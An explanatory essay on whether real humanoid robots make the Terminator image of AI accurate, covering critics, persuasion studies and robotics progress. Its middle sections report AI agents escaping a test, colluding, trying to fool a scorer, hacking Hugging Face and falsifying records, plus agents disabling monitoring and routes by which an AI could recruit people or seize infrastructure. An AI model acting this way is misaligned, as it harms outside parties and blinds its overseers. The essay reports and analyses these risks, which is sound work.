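# Do real humanoid robots make the robot image of AI more accurate?

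## The robot image of AI and what it would take for it to be accurate

The robot image of artificial intelligence (AI) is a picture or story that shows AI as a humanlike machine threatening people with physical force. It appears in films, on magazine covers and above news stories about almost any kind of AI. Researchers and campaigners have long objected that it is misleading, because the AI systems that worry them are software without a body. Since then, companies have begun to sell humanoids, which are robots with a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs, designed to work in spaces made for people. Companies now make tens of thousands of them a year, and the learned programs that move them are related to the ones behind chatbots. The image is therefore less obviously wrong than it used to be. It is accurate if the beliefs it encourages about AI and its dangers are true, which is a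 stricter test than whether the machine it shows exists.

### What the pictures show

The Terminator, from James Cameron's 1984 film, is the best-known case. It is a killing machine with red eyes and a metal skeleton covered in living human skin. Pictures usually show the skeleton and eyes but leave out the plot. The intelligence in the film is Skynet, a computer network that runs the defences of the United States. The audience hardly sees its computers. Skynet starts a nuclear war that kills most of humanity, and the Terminators come afterwards to hunt the survivors.

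The white android in stock photos rarely threatens anyone. AI Myths' *AI = shiny humanoid robots*, a page on a website that corrects misconceptions about AI, lists its usual poses: typing on a keyboard, working a calculator, standing at a blackboard, taking calls in a headset and, in at least one picture, using a stethoscope. These pictures contain only half of the robot image, the idea that AI has a humanlike body. The other half is the idea that the robot is dangerous, and stories about AI risk tend to be illustrated with both. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* describes the typical illustration as "an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon".

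### The complaint

The best-organised critics are probably Better Images of AI (2023), a non-profit collaboration that commissions alternative pictures and gives them away. Its members write that pictures of AI as sentient robots hide the responsibility of the people who develop the technology, and "can suggest the presence of robots where there are none". Two advisers to the project, Chubb and Çetin, give an example from 2022, when a Google employee claimed that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient. News outlets illustrated the story with pictures of robots, most commonly the Terminator, though LaMDA had no body and could only produce text.

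Maggie Mustaklem, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, points out in *Can AI Visuals Move Away from Blue Brains and Cyborgs?* (2024) that nobody would put a photo of a pear above a story about apples, because it would confuse readers. Yet editors put robots above stories about large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots. In the Reuters Institute interview *What's wrong with the robots?*, Mustaklem said that "there are no robots anywhere near large language models".

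AI Myths separates "inappropriate" robot pictures from "terrible" ones, a distinction that matters once real humanoids are on sale. In an inappropriate picture the robot itself is fine, but the story has nothing to do with robots. One example on the site is a toy robot above an article on AI in insurance. A terrible picture is bad in itself, because the robot is sexualised, white by default or doing something absurd. To avoid inappropriate pictures, AI Myths advises using a humanoid only when the story is explicitly about humanoids. The site notes that chatbots, for example, "are computer programs. They don't have hands, they don't type."

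A factory full of humanoids does nothing to answer the objection about placement. It could, however, answer an objection about what the picture contains, and critics have made that one too. Dihal and Duarte (2023), in *Better Images of AI*, drew on roundtables and workshops with more than 100 experts to write a guide for people who choose pictures. They recommend four tests:

- honesty: the picture shows what the technology can do and nothing more
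- humanity: it shows people working with AI, and does not make the AI look like a person
- necessity: the story needs a picture of AI in the first place
- specificity: the picture fits the particular technology

To illustrate honesty, they used the robot with the stethoscope. They wrote that images should not show medical AI this way because no such technology existed or was likely to exist.

It took about two years for a group at the University of California San Diego to get a humanoid robot to use a stethoscope. In *Humanoids in Hospitals* (Atar, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, moved a digital stethoscope along the standard listening points on a simulated patient's chest. It needed about six seconds to settle at each new point, and its own vibrations masked part of the sound. The robot squeezed a ventilation bag more regularly than three human volunteers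 did, but it was too weak to hold a patient's jaw open for a breathing tube.

So the guide's forecast was wrong, at least about the body. But a person directed the robot's examinations from a distance through teleoperation, which often uses a headset and hand controllers. In this case, the operator wore motion trackers and worked foot pedals while cameras followed the operator's fingers, and software turned the movements into commands for the robot's arms and hands. A photo of the scene would show the machine accurately but be quite misleading about who was making the decisions, so the image's accuracy is a separate question for the body and for the control.

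### Six claims

The robot image is easier to judge if we separate the roughly six beliefs that someone would form by taking it as a guide to AI.

1. Advanced AI has a body. The existence of some robot with some AI in it is not enough to make this true; the claim is about the most capable systems. Chatbots run on computers in data centres and have nothing to move. The closest link between them and robots is the robot foundation model, a large neural network that engineers train on varied data from robots, people and the web, and then use or adapt for many robot tasks. Even people who sell humanoids do not say that such models have caught up with chatbots. In China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026), the head of Unitree puts that moment in the future.

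2. The body is humanlike. Dihal and Duarte observed in 2023 that robots with AI in them tend not to look human at all. Humanoids are the exception, and some of them look a lot like the films. Brown (2026), in *I'm a 25-year-old founder who loves robots*, complains that most current humanoids are "militant, aggressively masculine, and plain creepy-looking". Brown runs a robot company and so has an interest in the matter, but the complaint is about real products.

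3. It acts by itself. No photograph can settle this, and video is not much better. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, ran an experiment with 9,341 people in six countries. Participants who watched robot videos without any explanatory text were right 52.4% of the time about whether a person was teleoperating the robot. A coin would do nearly as well.

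4. The body is the means of harm. The alternative is the software route: harm that an AI does through networks, code, money or persuasion, without a robot of its own. To cause trouble, a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would need "merely an internet connection", in the words of the Future of Life Institute.

5. The threat can be seen. A person in a room with a Terminator knows where the danger is. Much of what an AI does over a network leaves nothing to look at except logs, and someone has to think of reading them.

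6. The mind is inside the body, so that destroying the body ends the threat. The first film ends this way, with the Terminator in a hydraulic press. Real robots need not work like that. Their software may run partly on distant computers, and a company can load the same model into every unit it sells, so that crushing one robot leaves the others as they were. The later films drop the idea too: in the third, Skynet has spread over thousands of servers and has no core to blow up.

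Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others, and the growth of the robot industry is much better evidence for some than for others. Every humanoid robot built is some evidence for claim 2, and also for claim 1 if a capable model controls it. It is not in itself evidence for claims 4 to 6, which are about how danger works. Claim 3 depends on the software and on whether a person is controlling the robot remotely.

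In a photograph, Unitree's largest machine, the GD01, would pass almost perfectly for the robot image of AI, but it has a cockpit in its chest for a human pilot. Campbell (2026), who saw it at the company, reports in *The Robots Cometh* that it stands nine feet tall, weighs half a ton and has fists strong enough to knock down walls. Its designer took some inspiration from James Cameron's film *Avatar*.

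Surgery provides a less theatrical example. *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a humanlike body could hold an instrument steadily and precisely enough to assist a surgeon. A G1 robot held the camera while a surgeon operated on a cadaver's sinuses, and a human operator made the robot's decisions. The result supports claim 2 but has no bearing on claim 3.

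### Three ways to be accurate

There is a further complication, which is that people mean different things when they call a picture of a danger accurate.

People who call the robot image of AI accurate may mean that it shows something that exists. This is the honesty test in the guide by Dihal and Duarte, and by this test a new product can suddenly make an old picture accurate.

People who call the robot image accurate may mean that it shows how AI causes harm. A drawing of a burglar climbing through a window shows something that happens, but it is a poor guide to a town where burglars come in through unlocked doors. Whether the robot image is accurate in this sense depends on whether injuries, thefts or worse harms from AI come through machine bodies or through software.

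People who call an image of AI accurate may instead mean that it prompts the right precautions. An image of an invented machine can do that, just as a fable can, and a genuine photograph may fail to. This test is also the hardest to apply, because experts disagree about which precautions are right.

The Terminator does badly on the first test but could still do some good on the third, by making people wary of giving software control of weapons. It can also make them complacent. The Daily News' opinion column *Will AI destroy humanity?* (2026) starts from Skynet's control of the nuclear arsenal and argues that AI catastrophe is implausible, in part because people who have seen how the film ends are unlikely to make the same mistake. That may well be true of nuclear weapons, but the argument does not cover an AI that got its way through bank accounts and persuasion, without controlling any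 missiles. One column is only an illustration, and is weak evidence about readers in general.

*The Terminator* has, however, given people a name for an AI event that involved no robot. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some people called it "Skynet Day", according to ABC News' *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026). They took the name from the film's computer network, which the usual image of AI omits, rather than from its robot.

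### One photograph above two stories

Suppose an editor has a photograph of a Unitree G1, standing upright with its hands slightly raised, and two stories to illustrate.

One story is about factory robots. The IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026) gives the real example of a British company named Humanoid, which plans to place between 1,000 and 2,000 robots in the factories of Schaeffler, a German maker of motion technology, by 2032. The first are due in Germany between late 2026 and mid-2027, and will begin with jobs such as handling boxes. In the other story, which is invented, a chatbot has talked a pensioner into sending savings to a stranger.

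| What a reader may believe | Above the factory story | Above the chatbot story |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI has a body | True | False |
| 2. The body is humanlike | True | False, as there is no body |
| 3. It acts by itself | The photo cannot show this | Perhaps true of the chatbot, which is not in the photo |
| 4. The body is the means of harm | True if a robot falls on someone or drops a box | False: the harm came through words and a bank transfer |
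| 5. The threat can be seen | Mostly true | False |
| 6. Destroying the body ends the threat | True of one robot, but not of a fault in software that all of them share | False: there is nothing to smash |

The factory pairing does well on all three kinds of accuracy. Machines like this exist, and if one hurts a worker, the cause will most likely be its weight or its arms. The precautions the photo brings to mind, such as keeping a distance and knowing where the stop button is, are sensible. A strict editor would still ask for a different photo, because this one shows a G1 and Schaeffler's robots will come from another maker.

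The same photo does not fit the chatbot story because the G1, though a real robot, played no part in the harm. The photo can make readers think about keeping away from machines rather than about payment limits or telephoning a relative before sending money. It would fit no better if Unitree sold many more G1s.

Engineers now build vision-language-action models, robot foundation models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. If a chatbot's maker adapted its language model in this way and put it into a humanoid, a story about that model could fairly carry a photo of the robot. Mustaklem's remark that there are no robots anywhere near language models described most AI news well when she made it and still describes most chatbot stories, but it no longer holds as a general rule.

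People who accept all of this can still disagree about how much real humanoids have changed, because they give different weight to the six claims and to the three kinds of accuracy. There are three main views:

- The image misleads as much as it ever did, because the AI systems most worth worrying about can do their harm by the software route and need no body.
- Real humanoids have made the image partly accurate, because learned models now move humanlike bodies that share space with people and can hurt them.
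- Robots matter mainly as workers, because AI still depends on people to keep its power, chips and machines going, and capable robots could give it self-sufficiency, the ability to do without that labour.

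## The case that the image misleads because software needs no body

If a dangerous AI does not need a body, the number of humanoids in the world hardly matters. The Future of Life Institute makes the argument in a few lines of its page on AI myths. Two well-known books make it at length: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

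1. To do harm, an AI needs influence over the world, and a body is only one source of influence.
2. Networks, money and people already offer software that influence.
3. Companies can copy and improve software much faster than anyone can build machines.
4. The main danger from AI therefore does not wait for robots.

The first premise is hard to deny. A fraudster can ruin someone on another continent, and a general doesn't need to fire a gun. The Institute supports the premise by pointing out that people control tigers because people are smarter, even though tigers are stronger. The comparison is slightly awkward because people have bodies, and they control tigers with fences, rifles and trucks that somebody had to make. The example shows that a weak body with a good mind can beat a strong body, but it doesn't show that a mind can manage without a body.

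The argument therefore depends mostly on its second premise. The Institute lists four things that a superhuman AI might do over the internet: outsmart financial markets, invent things faster than human researchers, manipulate leaders, and develop weapons that people cannot understand. Trading and manipulation need only data and words, but someone has to build the inventions and weapons. The Institute answers that even if robots were physically impossible, a rich enough AI could pay or manipulate people to do its work without their knowing it, so the argument still relies on people for physical work.

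The Institute also objects to how the pictures portray the robot. It counts robots, conscious machines and evil machines as three misconceptions that newspapers combine in a single scenario. In its view, the trouble would come from a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal, much as people building a dam might flood an anthill without any malice toward ants.

The third premise, about speed, already has good support. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of experiments that began on July 8, 2026. Schaeffler's factories are due to have at most 2,000 humanoids by 2032. The difference in speed is very large, even though copies of a program need chips and electricity to run. Once a robot exists, its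 maker can send it a better model as easily as a phone company sends an update, so the delay is in building the hardware.

It is still unclear how much an AI can get done through networks, money and people. When the Institute wrote its page, nobody could do much to find out, and most people who worried about superhuman AI thought it was decades away. In 2026 there was evidence on two parts of the question, hacking and persuasion.

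### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 8 OpenAI began testing the hacking ability of AI agents. Because of a flaw in the test, some agents received impossible tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. By July 13 they had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat. By the afternoon of July 11 roughly 700 agents were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company with no role in their tasks.

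The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to the test. After reading the transcripts, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about the automatic scorer so that they could fool it. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, and answers the agents already had would have passed. Some agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

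Nothing in this account suggests hostility to Hugging Face. Like the ants in the Future of Life Institute's analogy, the company was in the way of a goal, which is how the institute expected AI to cause harm.

The break-in was also hard to see, whereas the robot image suggests a visible threat. OpenAI's staff were best placed to notice it, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. The break-in was hard to investigate afterwards, too, because METR's three investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and handed much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record.

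There was also no single controlling agent to shut down. The agent that started the main message board was not the one that did most to organise the work. A later agent succeeded it and, at its busiest, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, which other agents often divided up and passed on. The activity declined after a large number of the agents' runs stopped early on July 12. METR does not know why so many stopped then.

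California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company a public nuisance because its conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to order changes and take any profits from the practices in question. The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The two sides are closer on this than they may sound, since Bonta counts the break-in as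 one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The July break-in is very strong evidence that software without a body can attack a stranger, but weaker evidence of catastrophe. The lawsuit is about what OpenAI's conduct could lead to, but in this case the agents broke into another company's servers for the sake of a test score. Similarly, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had found that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish, or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

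Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, takes a darker view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Her view is compatible with METR's finding. The agents' purpose was trivial, but hundreds of them organised themselves and attacked an outside company before their maker noticed, and the same abilities would work equally well for a worse purpose.

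### How persuasive AI is in experiments

Hacking gets an AI into computers, but to get much done outside them it would need people, so it matters how well AI can persuade them. The most thorough test is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a set of four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations.

In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI or human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group that had chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

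The debaters among the human persuaders, including four world champions, chose the proposals, could prepare for three weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift in opinion, compared with the control group |
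|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI | none | about 13 points |

The gap was only three to eight points, but the AI led on all ten proposals. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

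The AI's advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote almost 300 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. That should worry anyone who hopes people will see through a dishonest AI, especially since participants could barely tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

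The fourth experiment is the most relevant to whether an AI could use people as its hands, because it measured people's actions. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus that the researchers had just given them. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 7 pence per person and the AI raised an extra 21 pence, about three times as much.

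Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers went back to participants after five to ten months. The AI's influence on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

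Other work has found a similar immediate effect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The models differed quite a lot. Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

### Why it works less well outside them

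In all of these experiments, people had agreed to be argued with. Kalla, Velez and Nikolovski tried something closer to ordinary life in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. Some had a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an unmodified chatbot, and some of those also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

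Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation. Because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate, the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

This result is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues, who also found that an open conversation has a large effect, but it suggests that such conversations are hard to bring about. A chatbot that persuades secretly has to wait for its topic to come up, and most people rarely ask a chatbot about economic policy. The result may therefore reflect how rarely the chatbot had a chance to persuade people more than how well it used those chances.

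*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, cites an estimate that an AI campaign would spend $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful, but it falls far short of controlling people's minds.

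Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for evidence of AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterm elections and did not find it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of the spending, lost heavily, and did worse than the polls had predicted. This part of the case is rather weak, because a bad year for Republicans could have hidden a small effect, and findings about advertisements may not apply to conversations.

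Text messages are a fairer test of whether software needs a body. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that used AI to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. In one, according to Tadepalli, only 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more.

Those figures are dismal for a campaign that needs half the electorate, but less so for an AI that needs helpers. If it wrote to a million people and got the same response rate, 17,000 would reply and between 1,700 and 3,400 would keep talking. Email fraud also relies on a small share of many recipients responding. People might respond differently to a stranger's proposal than to a political message, but the weakness that Simon and Tadepalli identify matters much less to an AI that can recruit whoever answers.

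### People as an AI's hands

An AI with money might not need to persuade people, because it could hire them. Many people already take instructions by email from clients they have never met, and a courier does not ask why a parcel has to go to a particular address. None of the experiments tested hiring, which is a serious gap, because paying people is probably an easier way to get them to act. It seems safe to assume that an AI could get people to do short, ordinary physical jobs.

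It is less safe for long projects. Monthly pay solves the problem of fading enthusiasm, but somebody also has to check the work, deal with mistakes and keep the parts fitting together. An AI could do some of this through cameras and reports. If the purpose is harmful, the AI also has to keep the workers from finding out. Dividing the project into innocent-looking pieces would help, as it does for human criminals, but each extra worker may become curious, and someone eventually has to put the pieces together.

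The hardest cases are those in which other people fight back. Suppose an AI wants to hold a building that the police are trying to enter. Workers it hires can see what is happening and can refuse, go home or call the police, and the AI cannot physically stop them. The task is not impossible, because people do terrible things for gangs and armies. But those organisations rely on loyalty and on threats from people who are physically present, so the AI would need to recruit human lieutenants before it could have human soldiers, and persuading people to give a pound to charity does not show whether it could do that.

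A robot body would be most useful to a dangerous AI at this point in the argument, because a machine under its control would not quit on learning the plan, as a human worker might. Anyone who argues that software needs no body should probably limit the claim to most kinds of harm, and leave open the kinds that require people to keep working against their own interests. The same problem arises on a larger scale with AI's own power and chips, which depend on years of human labour.

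An AI with willing allies could get round much of this. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that persuasive AI could concentrate influence in governments, companies and campaigns that already have plenty, or in the firms that build the models. Such organisations have staff, buildings and sometimes police. They would not need to trick anybody into working for a machine, because their staff would be working for their usual employer. The robot image leaves out this danger because it shows the machine on one side and all the people on the other.

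The evidence so far covers break-ins, changed opinions and small donations. Nothing in METR's reports or in the experiments comes close to an AI that recruits people on its own for a long physical project, let alone one that succeeds against resistance. How much this weakens the argument depends on which AI is meant. Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute were writing about systems much more capable than people, and they would not have expected weaker systems to cause a catastrophe. For the same reason, the events of 2026 give their view only limited support. The July attack confirms that an AI can do harm through a network, but the claim that it could do harm on the largest scale this way still rests on argument.

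### Machinery that software already controls

Defenders of the argument can also reply that an AI could act physically without people's help, because computers already operate pumps, power stations, railway signals and factory lines. An AI that got into those computers could control the machinery immediately, without having to build or hire any of it. This is presumably why Bonta's lawsuit mentions critical infrastructure, although the July agents attacked a software company.

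Human attackers have shown that software alone can cause physical effects. The computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine. People carried out both attacks without using a robot, and an AI with similar skills could in principle do the same. A networked humanoid would be one more machine it could take over.

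The reply helps the argument but also changes it a little. When software wrecks a centrifuge, a machine does physical harm, much as in the films. The image misleads by making that machine look like a person. A picture of a substation would be a better guide to this danger than either a Terminator or the glowing blue brain that editors sometimes use instead.

Machinery of this kind can also do only a few things. A circuit breaker can open and close, and a pump can run or stop. That is enough to cause a blackout or a flood, and in a hospital or a chemical plant it could be enough to kill people, but such machinery can't lay a cable or replace a burnt-out transformer. This limit would matter to an AI that aimed to keep running after an attack, since it would still need electricity, though it might not matter to one that aimed only to do damage.

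The blackout in Ukraine lasted a few hours. The attackers had worked entirely from a distance. But the power companies could not rely on their computers to undo the damage, so they sent workers to the substations to switch the power back on by hand.

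## The case that real robots have made the image partly accurate

Some AI now plainly has a body. The argument for picturing AI as software is about where the danger comes from, so it doesn't rule this out.

In 2020, the first three claims in the robot image, that advanced AI has a body, that the body is humanlike and that it acts by itself, were close to false. The AI systems in the news wrote text, played board games or recognised faces, and the impressive humanoids were separate machines. Boston Dynamics' Atlas could do gymnastics, but engineers had worked out its routines in advance and learned models played little part.

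The argument that the image has since become partly accurate goes roughly like this:

1. Learned models now move some humanoids without a person steering them.
2. These models are of the same kind as the ones behind chatbots, and engineers sometimes build them from the same model.
3. The first three claims are therefore true of some AI systems.
4. A picture invites several beliefs at once, and can be right about some and wrong about others.
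5. The robot image is partly accurate, and more so than it was in 2020.

The argument has no obvious advocate, and people who defend the comparison with *The Terminator* mostly do so on other grounds.

The third step is modest, since it does not cover the most capable AI systems. The fourth step is easier to dispute. A picture can be partly accurate, like a weather forecast that gets the rain right and the wind wrong, but readers take in a picture whole and are not told which parts are accurate. The picture might even mislead more once part of it is true, because someone who has watched a real humanoid robot cross a factory floor may be more likely to believe the rest.

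### A defence of the Terminator without the robots

skluug (2022), in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, was answering the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had said on a podcast that AI risk does not look much like *Terminator* and that crazy science fiction had damaged work on it. The pseudonymous blogger replies that the film gets the main thing right: people may build an AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals.

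According to skluug, critics also misremember the plot when they object that a real AI would have no reason to hate people. Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In the first film it attacks because it sees people as a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators try to shut it down. This is close to what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not reach the goal afterwards. The films make the war a fairly even fight, but skluug thinks that if real AI became much cleverer than people, "worse than Terminator" would describe it better than "not like Terminator".

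Matthew Yglesias, who had interviewed Piper, sided with the blogger in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He argues that the AI risk in the films is all in the part that happens offscreen, when Skynet starts a nuclear war. The essay quotes a BBC article that tried to calm readers by pointing out that AI systems were "a long way off being able to control a body". Yglesias calls this "a red herring" because a computer can obviously fire a missile.

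The BBC's reassurance is less convincing now than when it was made, which slightly supports the argument that the robot image has become partly accurate. But Yglesias thought it should never have reassured anybody, and he shares that view with people who say that software needs no body.

In *followup on terminator*, the blogger skluug concedes that the biggest flaw in the original defence of the Terminator comparison was that it didn't address the "misleading prominence of killer robots". One reader had complained that the film teaches people to think the danger is "concentrated in androids". Another objected that the film is almost entirely about humans winning physical fights, which would not happen if AI became vastly more capable all at once. Aryeh Englander, however, found that most listeners had no trouble setting the humanoids aside, and that the comparison made the risk feel more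 real to them. These are all anecdotes from people who spend a lot of time explaining AI.

These writers defend the part of the story that the usual picture leaves out. Their argument was as strong in 2022 as it is now, and a factory full of humanoids does not strengthen it.

### Musk's robot army

Elon Musk has probably used the language of the films to describe real humanoids more than any other manufacturer. eWeek's *Elon Musk Wants $1 Trillion to Build Tesla’s Robot Army* reports that, on a call with Tesla's investors in October 2025, he asked whether shareholders could remove him after he had built "this enormous robot army". He wanted enough voting power to have "a strong influence" over the robots, though "not control". Electrek (2025) found this very different from his earlier statements that AI was a threat to humanity and that he wanted a part in its development to keep it safe.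 Musk had called Tesla's Optimus robots an "army" before, according to VICE. Tesla had originally marketed them for chores such as folding laundry.

Musk was talking about an army with an owner, while Skynet's machines answer to no human, so he was not arguing that the robot image is accurate. If his remark points to a danger, it is that one person might command a very large number of robots.

In July 2026 Musk also told investors that the impressive demonstrations on the internet were "pre-programmed or remote controlled", and that no humanoid could yet do generalized tasks (PYMNTS, *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching*). He said Optimus would be the first. Musk has an obvious interest in criticizing his rivals, but if he was right, the claim that humanoids act by themselves was still mostly false in mid-2026.

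### The robots that jumped into molten steel

In September 2026 Figure AI, a California robot company, went out of its way to look like the films. It had a growing fleet of its third humanoid and no longer needed its second, the F.02. Taking the old robots apart would have delayed the next model by taking up its engineers' time, and the company did not want others to get its custom parts, so it asked the internet for ideas. According to Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026), Arnold Schwarzenegger, who plays the Terminator, replied that the company should melt them.

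Foundries in the United States and Mexico refused to let robots with lithium-ion batteries jump into their equipment, but one in Imatra, Finland, agreed. Figure's team trained a new model in simulation, using stunt artists' movements as a reference, and had robots practise by jumping off the second floor of a company building onto airbags. In Finland the team had 24 hours and six batches of steel. Each batch stayed liquid for about 20 minutes before a crust formed.

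The resulting film copies the end of *Terminator 2*. A lone robot walks out above the steel, takes hold of a chain and lowers itself in. Wilkins (2026), in *Horde of Obsolete Humanoid Robots Made to Hurl Themselves Into Vat*, calls this a "schlocky reference" and suspects the robot had plenty of human help with the chain. Near the end, several robots leap in. Schwarzenegger also appears, in full protective clothing. According to 凤凰网's *Figure机器人自跳熔炉！复刻《终结者》名场面，施瓦辛格亲自站台* (2026), a Chinese news report, he leads one robot to the furnace, then takes off his mask and adapts one of his famous lines. Figure turned the metal into souvenirs, which sold out at $1,900 each.

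The jumps are decent evidence that a humanlike machine can act by itself, in a narrow sense. Figure insists that the robots jumped autonomously. A policy, a learned model that turns sensor readings into movements, controlled their bodies and aimed them at a bucket in a building where they had never practised. But people chose the robots, the bucket and the moment, and they had trained the policy for this one stunt. A robot running it could not decide to stay on the balcony or to attack a foundry worker.

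At Imatra, people made the decision and the machines supplied the movement. In *Terminator 2* these roles are almost reversed. The machine decides that it has to be destroyed so that nobody can use its chip to build Skynet, but it cannot destroy itself, so Sarah Connor has to work the winch.

The likeness to *Terminator 2* is much weaker evidence, because Figure staged it by hiring the actor and rebuilding the scene. It shows that people who make humanoids know the film, rather than how the robot behaves when nobody has staged a scene. Unitree's GD01, which borrows from *Avatar*, raises the same problem. Some of the growing resemblance between robots and the robot image comes from copying, although a robot copied from a film still exists, which is enough to meet the loosest test of accuracy.

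The stunt counts against one part of the image, the idea that destroying the body ends the threat. Most of the F.02s are gone, but Helix, the AI model that Figure first ran on them, now runs on their successors.

### Different systems

The main objection to the partial-accuracy argument is that the robot image shows a single machine that is clever, humanlike and dangerous. The policy that jumped into the bucket could not have hacked Hugging Face, and the agents that did had no bodies. If the body belongs to one AI system and the danger to another, then no system matches the image, however many there are of each.

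A June news agency report, New Kerala's *AI at 'Terminator' Moment* (2026), for example, pairs a viral video of a dancing robot that hit a boy in China with a warning from the AI company Anthropic that AI could start to build its own successors. The report calls the two developments unrelated but suggests that together they may remind people of *The Terminator*. It admits that mixing them with science fiction "may be preposterous".

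The objection is that, although humanoid robots exist and use AI, facts about one kind of AI cannot make a picture of another kind more accurate. In 2020, this objection would have been almost impossible to answer.

### One model to plan and another to move

One reply is that the two kinds of AI are converging, and the best evidence comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes the laboratory's first robot model in this line, a vision-language-action model built on Gemini 2.0, one of Google's general models. By September 2025 the system had two parts, one for reasoning and one for movement. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that both came from the core Gemini family and that engineers had trained them further on different data. Many humanoids also use one model to plan and another to move, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics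 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026).

The version that Google released in July 2026 was its first to control a whole humanoid, from the feet to the fingertips. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, gives the example of asking Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, to put a watering can in a green bin on a low shelf. In outline, a request like this goes through four stages:

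1. The planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, receives the request along with live video of the room.
2. It works out the steps and writes them as text, including instructions to whatever software controls the robot.
3. A vision-language-action model turns each instruction, together with the camera images, into movements of the legs, arms and hands.
4. The planning model keeps watching the video to judge whether the step has worked, and can order another try.

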